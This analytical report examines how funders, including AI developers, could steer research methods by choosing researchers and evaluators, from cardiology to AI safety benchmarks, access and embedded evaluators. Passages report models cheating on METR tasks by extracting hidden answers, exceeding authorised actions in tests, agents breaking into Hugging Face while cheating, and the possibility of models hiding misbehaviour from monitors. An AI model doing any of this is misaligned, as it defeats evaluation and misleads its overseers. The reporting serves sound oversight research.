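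This pattern would suit companies that want attention on users' choices rather than on their own designs. It resembles industrial distraction more than selection among rival methods, because the groups study different questions. It may also have an innocent explanation, such as theoretical work on networks needing less help from companies. The study didn't compare findings within a topic, so it can't show whether researchers with company ties reach more favourable answers to the same question.

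The design also cannot separate selection from influence, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge. Companies may support people who already study misinformation, or their support may draw people towards it. The records include the year of each tie, so a follow-up could compare what researchers worked on before and after their first tie, with colleagues of the same age who had no ties as a control.

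### The evidence for each step

The quality of the evidence varies widely between steps of the mechanism. The evidence that companies choose researchers because of their methods comes mainly from case histories, above all Morganroth's. The social media data show that support is concentrated, which selection requires, but they don't show what the companies were looking for.

There is more direct evidence that industry ties are associated with influence. Besides the difference in impact, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 34 per cent of the academics who edited the articles had industry ties, compared with 21 per cent of authors. Authors with six or more articles in the sample almost always had such ties. But it is uncertain whether the ties increase influence, because companies may seek out people who are already prominent.

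Evidence from medicine is less clear. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* reports that industry funded 68 per cent of 600 highly cited trials published after 2018. Oostrom quotes a similar estimate, about 70 per cent, for industry's share of all trials. The two figures cover different sets of trials, but they give no reason to think that industry-funded trials attract more citations than others. Industry's influence here may come from the number of trials it pays for.

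In the models, colleagues also take everyone's results at face value. Oostrom cites some evidence that doctors discount trials with pharmaceutical funding, which would weaken the immediate effect of a grant. Discounting would weaken the slow effect less, because researchers who learned a favourable method from a funded teacher may have no company money to declare.

That slow effect has the weakest support. The spread of suppression trials is ambiguous evidence for it, and none of the large studies described here tracks whose methods students from funded and unfunded laboratories go on to use.

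Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto consider simulations important partly because the available data either can't be used to detect the mechanism or come from cases too specific to generalise. This is a fair description of the evidence so far, but dated grants, publication lists and records of who supervised whom would be enough to test both how funders choose researchers and how those researchers' methods spread, in a field where academics design their own studies.

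## Selection signals open to AI developers

AI safety research meets several of the conditions for industrial selection. Researchers disagree about how to tell whether an AI model is safe. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), can offer outside researchers money, computing power and special access to the models. These companies also have a stake in the findings, because they can release a model sooner if researchers agree that it is safe enough or that a safeguard works.

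The parts of Holman and Bruner's model correspond to AI research roughly as follows:

| In the model | With the heart drugs | In AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's option (B) | Give the patient the drug | Release the model, or rely on the safeguard |
| Better option (A) | Leave the patient untreated | Delay the release, or strengthen the safeguard |
| A scientist's method | Counting extra heartbeats or counting deaths | Benchmarks, test set-ups and research agendas |
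| Funding boost | Money for more trials | Money, computing power and model access |
| How methods spread | Students trained in funded laboratories | Fellowships, hiring and citation |

A developer choosing among researchers needs a selection signal, an observable feature of a researcher or project that predicts how favourable the results will be. Joel Morganroth's published preference for counting extra heartbeats was one. An AI developer could look at a researcher's benchmarks, her agenda, the access she asks for, her training, or her record of evaluating earlier models. No published study seems to have shown that choosing researchers in this way has changed the methods used in AI safety.

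### Selection by technology companies

In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of industrial selection to companies that run social media, search engines and AI systems. They argue that these companies are already manipulating research on their products, and that selection is one of several means. Unlike most other industries, tech companies control the data as well as much of the money. Researchers often can't find out what a platform's users see without its permission, whereas a cardiologist could still count deaths without a drug company's support.

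The paper's clearest example is a collaboration between academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The two academics who led it already had ties to Meta. They could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data-sharing programme, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

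Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect such choices to have lasting effects. Researchers with privileged data can publish larger studies in better journals, and some later edit those journals or review other people's papers. This would help spread the methods the company chose them for.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on individual cases, nearly all from social media. Many of these cases involve buried research or biased design rather than selection. The paper says little about AI beyond noting that companies promote its benefits, and it doesn't measure whether the methods of favoured researchers spread.

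### Where the comparison is weak

Developers do much of the research on their own models, so they often have no need to select researchers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported results from a new test it had built to examine whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. If the test turned out to be unrepresentative, the fault would be biased design rather than selection. Selection becomes useful when a developer wants the credibility of outside researchers.

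Some developers also gain from finding risks, especially in a competitor's product. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found worrying behaviour in two of OpenAI's models but judged two others to be at least as well aligned with people's intentions as its own. So a developer will sometimes publish a comparison that favours a rival. If developers with opposed interests fund different researchers, their influence may partly cancel out, but not where they all want the same conclusion, for example that the industry's usual safeguards are good enough.

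Results about AI models also go out of date quickly. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, less than three months before OpenAI launched Astra. The heart drugs stayed the same for years, so each new trial added to what doctors knew about them. Extra studies of an AI model lose much of their value when its successor is released, which weakens the immediate effect of a grant. A benchmark or a researcher's training can outlast many models, so a grant's slower effect on methods may matter more in AI than it did in cardiology.

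### Benchmarks and scoring rules

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers publish the benchmarks they use, and if the tasks are public, a developer can run them on its own model before deciding whom to fund. With a public benchmark, a developer can estimate researchers' success rates quite closely, though no real company knows them exactly. A developer that used these estimates to choose whom to fund would favour researchers whose tests make its models look good.

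Such a choice could make a large difference, because defensible tests of the same model can give very different results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for Astra of 62.7 per cent under one test set-up and 99.9 per cent under another. In the first, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the second, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but when both set-ups used the "high" setting, the scores were still 54.8 and 99.9 per cent.

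ARC Prize, which maintains the benchmark, has good reason to use each set-up. The first makes comparisons fair by treating every company's model alike, and the second measures how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), in which two of its employees reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the model kept its reasoning and condensed its history. They recommended that people comparing models rely on tests with these settings, since ChatGPT uses them too. The argument is sound, because a test that discards a model's memory will underestimate a product that keeps it, but it also favours tests on which OpenAI's models do better. ARC Prize now reports results from both set-ups, so in this case the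 public can see the disagreement.

If two scientists in Holman and Bruner's model test the same option and σ is 0.05, their success rates differ by about 6 percentage points on average. The gap between Astra's two best ARC-AGI-3 scores is more than six times as large. This example is extreme, and ARC-AGI-3 measures ability rather than safety, but the gap suggests that a developer may have much more variation to exploit than the company in the model does.

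Readers don't always correct for such differences. OpenAI gave the 99.9 per cent score in its launch announcement. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own coverage, then mistakenly compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the other set-up. The like-for-like comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

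Scoring rules can matter as much as the test set-up. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's software tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
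|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It is also unclear which figure would suit OpenAI, because a developer wants its model to look capable when selling it but may want a lower figure when arguing that the model isn't dangerous. By contrast, the company in Holman and Bruner's model always wants more successes for B.

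METR still concluded that the model didn't reach OpenAI's "critical" level for automating AI research. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An evaluator whose own test fails may have to rely on the developer's evidence.

Statistical thresholds are another kind of scoring rule. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta used a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) in a study of its platform's benefits for well-being. Studies of possible harm to democracy used a stricter correction for testing many hypotheses at once. One of them found a 2.6 per cent fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The correction made this result non-significant, although it would have passed the tests Meta had used for benefits. Some statisticians defend each practice, so a company could fund researchers who already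 preferred the one that suited it.

Researchers have even more room to disagree about safety, because they must first decide what counts as harm. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94 per cent of which disclosed uncertainty about how to label their items. They also interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful.

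Another interviewee said companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign. He thought a benchmark mainly let a company say its product was fine, because nobody had established what should follow from a bad score. The interviewees in industry said their employers based real decisions on internal tests, user logs and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, not on published benchmarks. If this is typical, funding a flattering benchmark would influence outsiders more than the company's own engineers.

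The interviewees also knew little about who used their benchmarks, and four of the five had not updated theirs since publication. A developer that adopted a benchmark and paid for its upkeep could therefore give it a considerable advantage over competing benchmarks. But five interviews are too few to show how common this is, and these benchmarks covered topics such as bias and toxic language, not catastrophic risks.

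A decisive test would limit the damage, as the large survival trial did with the heart drugs, but AI safety doesn't yet have one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much about how a model behaves in other settings.

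There seems to be no documented case of a developer funding outside researchers because their benchmarks gave it good results. A developer that funded a researcher whose benchmark gave it a high score might have done so because it thought the benchmark was well made or close to how customers use its product. To tell whether the score or the benchmark's quality was the reason, one would need to know whether the developer also funded equally good benchmarks on which it scored badly.

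### Research agendas

A researcher who applies for a grant tells the funder what she wants to study and how. A developer can use this information to favour agendas that suit it. For example, it might support work on making models safer to release and neglect work on whether to release them at all.

The main joint fund is the AI Safety Fund, set up in late 2023 with over $10 million. The money came from philanthropic donors and from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the 11 projects in the fund's newest group received more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $450,000 each. The fund chose them from over 100 proposals, so it could be selective.

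At least two of the 11 projects could produce results that a developer would dislike. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and FAR.AI is studying how far the safety of language models falls short against adversaries. Judging by their titles, none of the projects is about whether developers should slow down or withhold a model. This could reflect the funders' preferences, or perhaps nobody proposed such a project, because the fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The rejected proposals would help to settle this, but the announcement doesn't describe them.

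The Meridian Institute, an outside body, managed the fund at first. After the institute announced in June 2025 that it would close, the Forum took over and now plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects aimed at urgent problems. Narrow calls are a sensible way to spend a small sum, but they let the funder decide more of the research agenda in advance.

A funder can also influence who applies. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They argue that describing a grant programme in technical terms discourages researchers from proposing studies of how AI affects people. Their examples are programmes run by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. If they are right, a funder could select for a method without rejecting any proposals. But this is their interpretation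 of the programmes' wording, and they didn't test whether different wording would have attracted different applicants.

A funder that doesn't build AI models can be just as selective. In 2025 the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months on technical safety research. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas and stars its favourites, such as experiments on whether a model can pretend to share its trainers' goals. It sets a high bar for others, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and new approaches to controlling systems more intelligent than people. The organisation says the list is biased towards areas its evaluators know well.

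Evaluators' expertise is a good innocent explanation for a narrow agenda, since they can judge proposals more reliably in areas they understand, whoever employs them. The call was worth about four times as much as the AI Safety Fund, the developers' joint fund, had raised in total, so that fund probably can't steer the field by itself. Developers also make grants separately, and any estimate of their share of total funding would have to include those.

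### Access, credits and computing power

Anyone can test a released AI model by paying for each use, and a developer can reduce that cost by giving researchers free credits. Some questions require more access than credits provide. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a less restricted version of the model and its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company.

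METR took some comfort from how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved less, it might be safer or might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour from OpenAI's monitoring. METR says that a traditional test before release can't distinguish between these possibilities, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

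Researchers who ask a developer for access must explain why they want it, and the developer may also know how they used earlier access. A developer that granted requests on this basis would favour researchers who study what it is willing to show. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a project in which Meta agreed to give four selected laboratories data about teenage users, but not the specific content those teenagers saw. Meta had found in its own research that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5 per cent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for others. Without data on content, the four laboratories couldn't have discovered this difference, however careful they were.

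Companies have ordinary reasons to restrict access, including users' privacy, trade secrets and the danger of sharing a model without safeguards. These reasons don't explain why one qualified applicant gets access and another doesn't. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the qualified applicants who were accepted with those who were refused. No such comparison seems to exist for AI developers.

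Credits could also change a field's methods without selection of individuals. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI because it would have cost about $300,000. These are two people's estimates for very different projects, but even a much smaller difference in cost would let researchers with cheap methods publish more, as researchers with quick and careless methods did in Smaldino's model.

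Free credits would increase this advantage, because they are worth a lot to someone who runs thousands of automated tests and very little to someone who interviews users. This would happen even if a developer gave the same credits to every applicant or chose recipients at random.

The result would be a bias in the developer's favour only if computational methods made its models look safer than they are, and it isn't obvious that they do. Several of Bo and colleagues' interviewees thought automated tests fail to capture what harm means to people, which would make them too lenient. But METR used automated tasks to discover GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

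### Fellowships, hiring and citation

In AI safety, fellowships and jobs are the nearest equivalent to the training of newcomers in Holman and Bruner's model. An application shows what the applicant has worked on and who trained her, so a developer can tell which methods she is likely to use. Choosing fellows on this basis would favour people who already use methods like those of the developer's own researchers.

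Bo and colleagues write that existing fellowships at non-profits and companies reflect the field's "methodological insularity". They also found that senior researchers steer their juniors. One interviewee's mentors opposed research with human participants, and a doctoral student described making a thesis look like conventional AI research to include the questions the student cared about. This supports the model's assumption that methods pass from teacher to student. But the student's adviser was a computer scientist who wanted better benchmark scores, and Bo and colleagues don't report that a developer paid for any of this.

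The field is also young. The survey's respondents had worked in AI safety or ethics for an average of 4.4 years. A community that takes in many newcomers can change its methods much faster than the one in Holman and Bruner's model. Fellowships could therefore have a large effect within a few years, whoever pays for them.

One ordinary reason fellows resemble their mentors is that people can only teach methods they know. Employers also hire for the skills they need. Hiring differs from funding because a researcher who joins a company may stop teaching and may need permission to publish. A developer that hired everyone with favourable methods could therefore leave its critics to train students.

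Even counting the people whom companies have supported is hard. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than 1,000 recipients of Meta's grants and fellowships named on the company's research blog, but only 472 papers in a publication database in which independent academics acknowledged Meta funding. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one is a count of people and the other of papers, but the team also found individual researchers who hadn't disclosed their ties.

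Citation can spread methods too, because researchers often copy the design of well-known papers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They used the papers' acknowledgements to identify those with industry funding. The industry-funded share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. For papers published between 2018 and 2022, they compared citations by type of funding:

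| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | "Highly cited" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 12% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4% |
| None declared | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 2% |

The medians differ clearly, but the last column is misleading. Its percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. Industry-funded papers had an h-index of 570, meaning that 570 of them had at least 570 citations each. For papers with public or non-profit funding, the h-index was 893. Papers in the second group therefore needed more citations to count towards its percentage, which exaggerates the industry's lead over that group.

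Gnewuch and Ruas also report a weak correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and say that funding accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation. The usual calculation, squaring the correlation, gives less than 2 per cent. Funding might also have little to do with the extra citations. Companies may support researchers who are already well known, and companies also publish software and datasets that their users cite.

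The paper's title also refers to "greater insularity", meaning that industry-funded papers mostly cite one another. The evidence for this is weak, because industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded work only 2 percentage points more than average, and the tendency to cite work from the same group was stronger in the other two groups.

The study shows that industry-funded papers attract more attention, which is one step in the mechanism. It covers AI in general and stops in 2022, and it doesn't record which methods the papers used or whether their results suited the funder. Bo and colleagues asked about methods in AI safety, but they didn't compare researchers with and without developer funding. So neither study can show whether that funding has changed the field's methods. Even if a study followed researchers over time, the low cost of computational work could also explain any drift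 towards it.

### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, several developers promised to let outsiders examine them more closely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI soon made a similar pledge. At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which according to NPR included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

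AI developers choose their outside evaluators, and experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* see this as a threat to independence. An evaluator's earlier reports show which tests it prefers and how severely it interprets the results. A developer also learns during negotiations whether an evaluator will accept limits on what it can publish. Choosing on these grounds would favour lenient or compliant evaluators. A single appointment could matter more than a single grant, because few other people would have enough access to contradict the evaluator's findings.

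Selection can also combine with the suppression of research if a developer appoints only evaluators who let it block their reports. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

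The new arrangements have been changing quickly. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it only wanted to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major cuts.

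On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can remove material in a few categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

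METR has more freedom than Anthropic's other evaluators. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has created three levels of access, and METR is so far the only organisation at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. If a developer used evaluators' reports to decide whom to move to a higher level, such a system could reward them for reports the developer likes. It could equally reward competence and care with secrets, and the arrangements are too new for anyone to have observed whether these matter more than favourable reports.

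Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Clubic reports that Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial independence from the company. Accenture may well be competent and honest, but it has more to lose from a dispute with Anthropic than an evaluator with no other business there.

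The same organisations appear in several of these arrangements. SecureBio, Faculty and Apollo Research, another prominent evaluator, all received grants from the AI Safety Fund. A grant could help an organisation build the record that later wins it an appointment, but the simpler explanation for the overlap is that few organisations can do this work. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as a handful of small groups, so anyone choosing an evaluator will often choose the same ones.

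CNBC also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. If the dismissals made other staff afraid to speak to evaluators, the evaluators would learn less, but through intimidation rather than selection.

METR's record is evidence that developers don't choose only lenient evaluators. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in the same way. It also helped document how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Anthropic still gave METR more access than anyone else. A developer under public scrutiny may gain more from a trusted evaluator than from a lenient one. That incentive is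 weaker for narrow reviews that attract little attention, and those are the reviews for which Anthropic has kept the right to refuse publication.

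## Remedies and how they can backfire

Most rules about company money are meant to keep individual researchers honest. Holman and Bruner discuss a typical 2014 guide for scientists who accept industry funding. It recommends protection for whistle-blowers, money from several sources, freedom to publish, regular contact with a wide range of people with a stake in the research, and independent oversight. Holman and Bruner don't object to any of this advice, but they point out that a field could follow it perfectly and still drift towards the funder's conclusion.

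They think this is what happened with the heart drugs. On their account, there was no wrongdoing to report, dissenters regularly attended the conferences, and the Food and Drug Administration oversaw the process. In such a case, a company may even benefit from letting researchers publish freely, because those whose methods favour its product will produce favourable papers without being pressured.

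Disclosure is a little more useful, since readers who know that a company paid for a trial can give it less weight. But they can't learn from it about trials that nobody had the money to run, or about researchers who took no company money themselves but learned a method favourable to the company in a laboratory it funded.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends similar rules for people who audit AI developers, including public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between an auditor and a developer, and limits on selling the developer other services. These rules make it less likely that money will sway an auditor. But an auditor who has always used lenient tests and has no ties to any developer would satisfy all of them.

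### Public funding based on merit

In a second experiment, Holman and Bruner tested whether public money is a better remedy, since a public agency has no product to sell. The company funds every scientist whose success rate for B, the worse option, exceeds the true average by more than 0.04, and each grant pays for 20 extra trials a round. An agency modelled on the American National Science Foundation then funds every scientist who runs more than 75 trials a round.

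Under a merit-based policy, the agency counts all of those trials, including the ones the company paid for. Under what Holman and Bruner call a selective policy, it ignores the company's trials. A scientist who runs 60 trials of her own and 20 that the company pays for would qualify under the merit-based policy with 80 trials, but not under the selective policy, which counts only 60. A colleague who also runs 60 trials, but whose method doesn't favour B, would qualify under neither.

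In the simulations, merit-based funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, because the agency gave a disproportionate share of its money to scientists the company already supported. The selective policy, by contrast, made the community significantly more accurate.

A calculation from the model's rules helps explain the difference. Suppose σ is 0.05 and a public grant pays for 100 extra trials. Scientists' own output is spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials, so half of them pass the threshold of 75 without help. Under the merit-based policy, company-funded scientists need only 55 trials of their own, and 90 per cent have that many.

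| Source of funding | Average trials, company-funded scientists | Average trials, other scientists | Chance that the company's preferred methods take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company only | 95 | 75 | 62% |
| Company and merit-based agency | 185 | 125 | 79% |
| Company and selective agency | 145 | 125 | 47% |

The figures in the last column come from the standard Moran formula, for a community in which four of the 20 scientists qualify for company money, about the expected number. Without any funding, those four scientists' methods would have a 20 per cent chance of spreading to the whole community.

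The selective policy reduces the company's influence because both groups receive the same amount of public money on average, which makes the company's 20 trials a smaller part of the total. But even though each public grant in this example is five times as large as the company's, the company's preferred methods are still more than twice as likely to take over as they would be without any funding.

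Raising the threshold makes the merit-based policy worse. If the agency required more than 90 trials, 60 per cent of company-funded scientists would qualify, compared with 20 per cent of the others. If it required more than 100, only company-funded scientists could qualify. An agency that tried to support only the best researchers could therefore end up following the company's choices most closely.

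Something similar may have happened in cardiology. Holman and Bruner note that many of the industry-funded researchers also had grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that company money helped them win those grants.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that the model of the selective policy assumes that the funding agency already knows which research has industry funding. A real agency would have to find out, which would be hard because companies pay for most research and disclosures of financial conflicts are often unreliable.

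By the same calculation, the selective policy is better than no public funding only if the agency can identify more than about two-thirds of the company-funded scientists. If it identifies fewer, enough of the others qualify for public money because of their company trials that the funding increases the company's advantage. In the study of social media research by Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, only about two in five articles with industry ties revealed one to readers.

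An agency could track support better than a reader by requiring applicants to list every grant, but it would still have trouble with other kinds of support, such as data supplied by a company. Holman and Bruner also expect opposition to a policy of ignoring scientific work when assessing a scientist. Researchers could reasonably complain that the work was sound. However, the policy would only stop the work from counting towards a grant, and colleagues could still use the results.

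### Funding by lottery

An agency can run a lottery without knowing who funded which research. If it gave the same 100 trials to half the scientists, chosen at random, company-funded scientists would average 145 trials and the others 125, the same averages as under a selective policy with perfect information.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto tested random funding in their own model, in which the industry has to learn by trial and error which scientists suit it. When a random funder worked alongside the industry, the industry needed a more diverse community to move the consensus to the false hypothesis. The community still took longer to agree on the true hypothesis than with random funding alone, and in some runs it never did.

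When there is also a random funder, the industry needs more diversity for most results to favour the false hypothesis. By a rough calculation, the standard deviation must exceed about 0.25, compared with about 0.115 when the industry is the only funder. The estimate of 0.25 assumes that the industry has learned which scientists suit it, that the random funder supports half the community each round, and that each grant pays for a separate study.

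Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest that allocating even part of a research budget at random might work much better than funding on merit. They didn't simulate a merit-based funder, so this comparison relies on Holman and Bruner's results from a different model. They also say modellers should study the drawbacks of lotteries before anyone commits to one.

Random funding helps in the model because the average method points towards the truth, so a random sample of studies will usually support the true hypothesis. A lottery can't help in this way once most of a field measures the wrong thing. By the mid-1980s, a lottery among cardiologists would probably have paid for many more trials of whether drugs suppressed extra heartbeats. Random funding is therefore more useful before a favoured method has spread.

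Critics of lotteries worry more about quality. The philosopher Michael Polanyi defended peer review in 1962 as a way to keep cranks and dabblers out of science, even if it sometimes rejected an original project that deserved support. The philosopher Donald Gillies has argued that losing such projects does more harm than funding some poor ones, and he favours random selection.

*Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour* compares these approaches in a simulation. Possible projects lie on a map, with similar ones close together, and some are more significant than others. A panel that resembles peer review can judge only projects close to earlier ones, and it funds the most significant of those. A lottery did slightly worse than the panel on a map of 50 by 50 projects but far better on one of 500 by 500, presumably because the panel never considered most of the larger map. Each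 result is an average of only five runs. Every funded project delivers an accurate result, so the simulation supports lotteries as a way to make discoveries but doesn't test whether they reduce bias.

Most practical proposals partly address Polanyi's concern by having reviewers reject weak applications before a lottery chooses among the rest. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) found that the review stage can matter more than the lottery. They simulated 100 laboratories that differed in how often their studies found an effect that wasn't there. Each study cost money, and new laboratories copied the methods of those that published most.

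When funders rewarded past publications, methods became steadily worse. A pure lottery slowed the decline, but the methods ended up just as bad. Smaldino and colleagues describe lotteries as neutral, so they can't oppose a strong selective force. A lottery that excluded laboratories with a false positive rate above 30 per cent in many cases reduced the share of published findings that were false by about 60 per cent compared with a pure lottery. The benefit was smaller when individual grants were very large, because a laboratory that won one early could publish a great deal before it needed another.

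The pure lottery does worse here than in the other models because careless methods produce more positive results, which are easier to publish whoever pays for the research. Random funding can reduce an advantage that comes from company grants, but not one that a method has regardless of who funds it. In the heart drug research, trials of suppression had both kinds of advantage. They attracted company money, and they would have been quicker and cheaper than trials of survival even under a lottery.

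Screening for rigour might not have helped either, because reviewers who accepted suppression as the standard would have had no reason to reject a careful trial of it. Smaldino and colleagues admit that rigour is hard to judge and suggest looking for signs such as open data, open code and preregistration (publishing a study's plan before it begins).

In research on technology companies, however, these signs can favour industry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that independent researchers often may not share data from a platform, whereas a company can share as much of its own as it likes. A company can also examine its data privately before it registers a study. Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 American election cited preregistration as evidence that it had hidden nothing. But when the researchers published, they didn't disclose that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures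 that reduced harmful content during the study period. A lottery that used these signs as its entry test could exclude many independent researchers before the draw.

### Whether to reduce methodological diversity

Industrial selection needs differences in method, so a regulator could try to remove them by requiring every laboratory to use one standard test.

In the model, setting σ to zero gives everybody an accurate method, but a real committee would have to choose the test without knowing in advance which method is accurate. With σ at 0.05, a community that adopted one scientist's method at random would have a 24 per cent chance of choosing one that favours B. The risk would be far smaller if all 20 scientists kept their own methods, tested both options equally and shared everything.

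A standard also gives a company a single decision to influence. The regulator's acceptance of suppression as the standard measure, after the manufacturers' conference, reduced the diversity of methods in cardiology in the companies' favour. The trial that exposed the drugs' dangers counted deaths, as Bernard Lown's group had continued to do. If every cardiologist had adopted the standard measure and stopped studying survival, the error could have lasted longer.

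A better approach is to let researchers keep different methods but require evidence that each method measures what they claim it does. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue for this in AI evaluation in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). They point out that an evaluator may apply a method correctly even though it can't support her conclusion. Forensic scientists already review the evidence behind their examination methods, and the American nuclear regulator expects companies to compare computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data.

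For the heart drugs, such a check would have meant testing whether patients whose extra heartbeats a drug suppressed lived longer. That required only one trial, though a long and expensive one, and its result would have applied to every study that used the measure. AI safety tests are harder to check, because the catastrophes haven't happened and researchers have no record to compare the tests with. Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators should disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. Disclosure wouldn't give a developer the answer it wants, but it would make a convenient benchmark harder to present as an established one.

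### Assigning evaluators

AI developers usually choose and pay their own outside evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency refused to give a bank's securities the top rating, the bank could go to another. This encouraged agencies to be lenient to win business. But the bank could gain even if every agency honestly applied its own method, because it needed only one agency whose method gave the top rating.

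Their alternative is a compulsory fund. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect fees from AI companies, assign an evaluator to each job and pay for the work. The companies would have no say in who evaluated them and no part in running the fund. Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing arrangements:

- American law requires public companies and broker-dealers to pay fees that support the board overseeing their auditors. A similar levy on AI developers wouldn't depend on their goodwill.
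- Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about users' posts. The trust holds the board members' contracts, but the board still relies on Meta to add more money.
- The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the American government and vehicle manufacturers. Independent committees oversee and review the research, separately from the sponsors.

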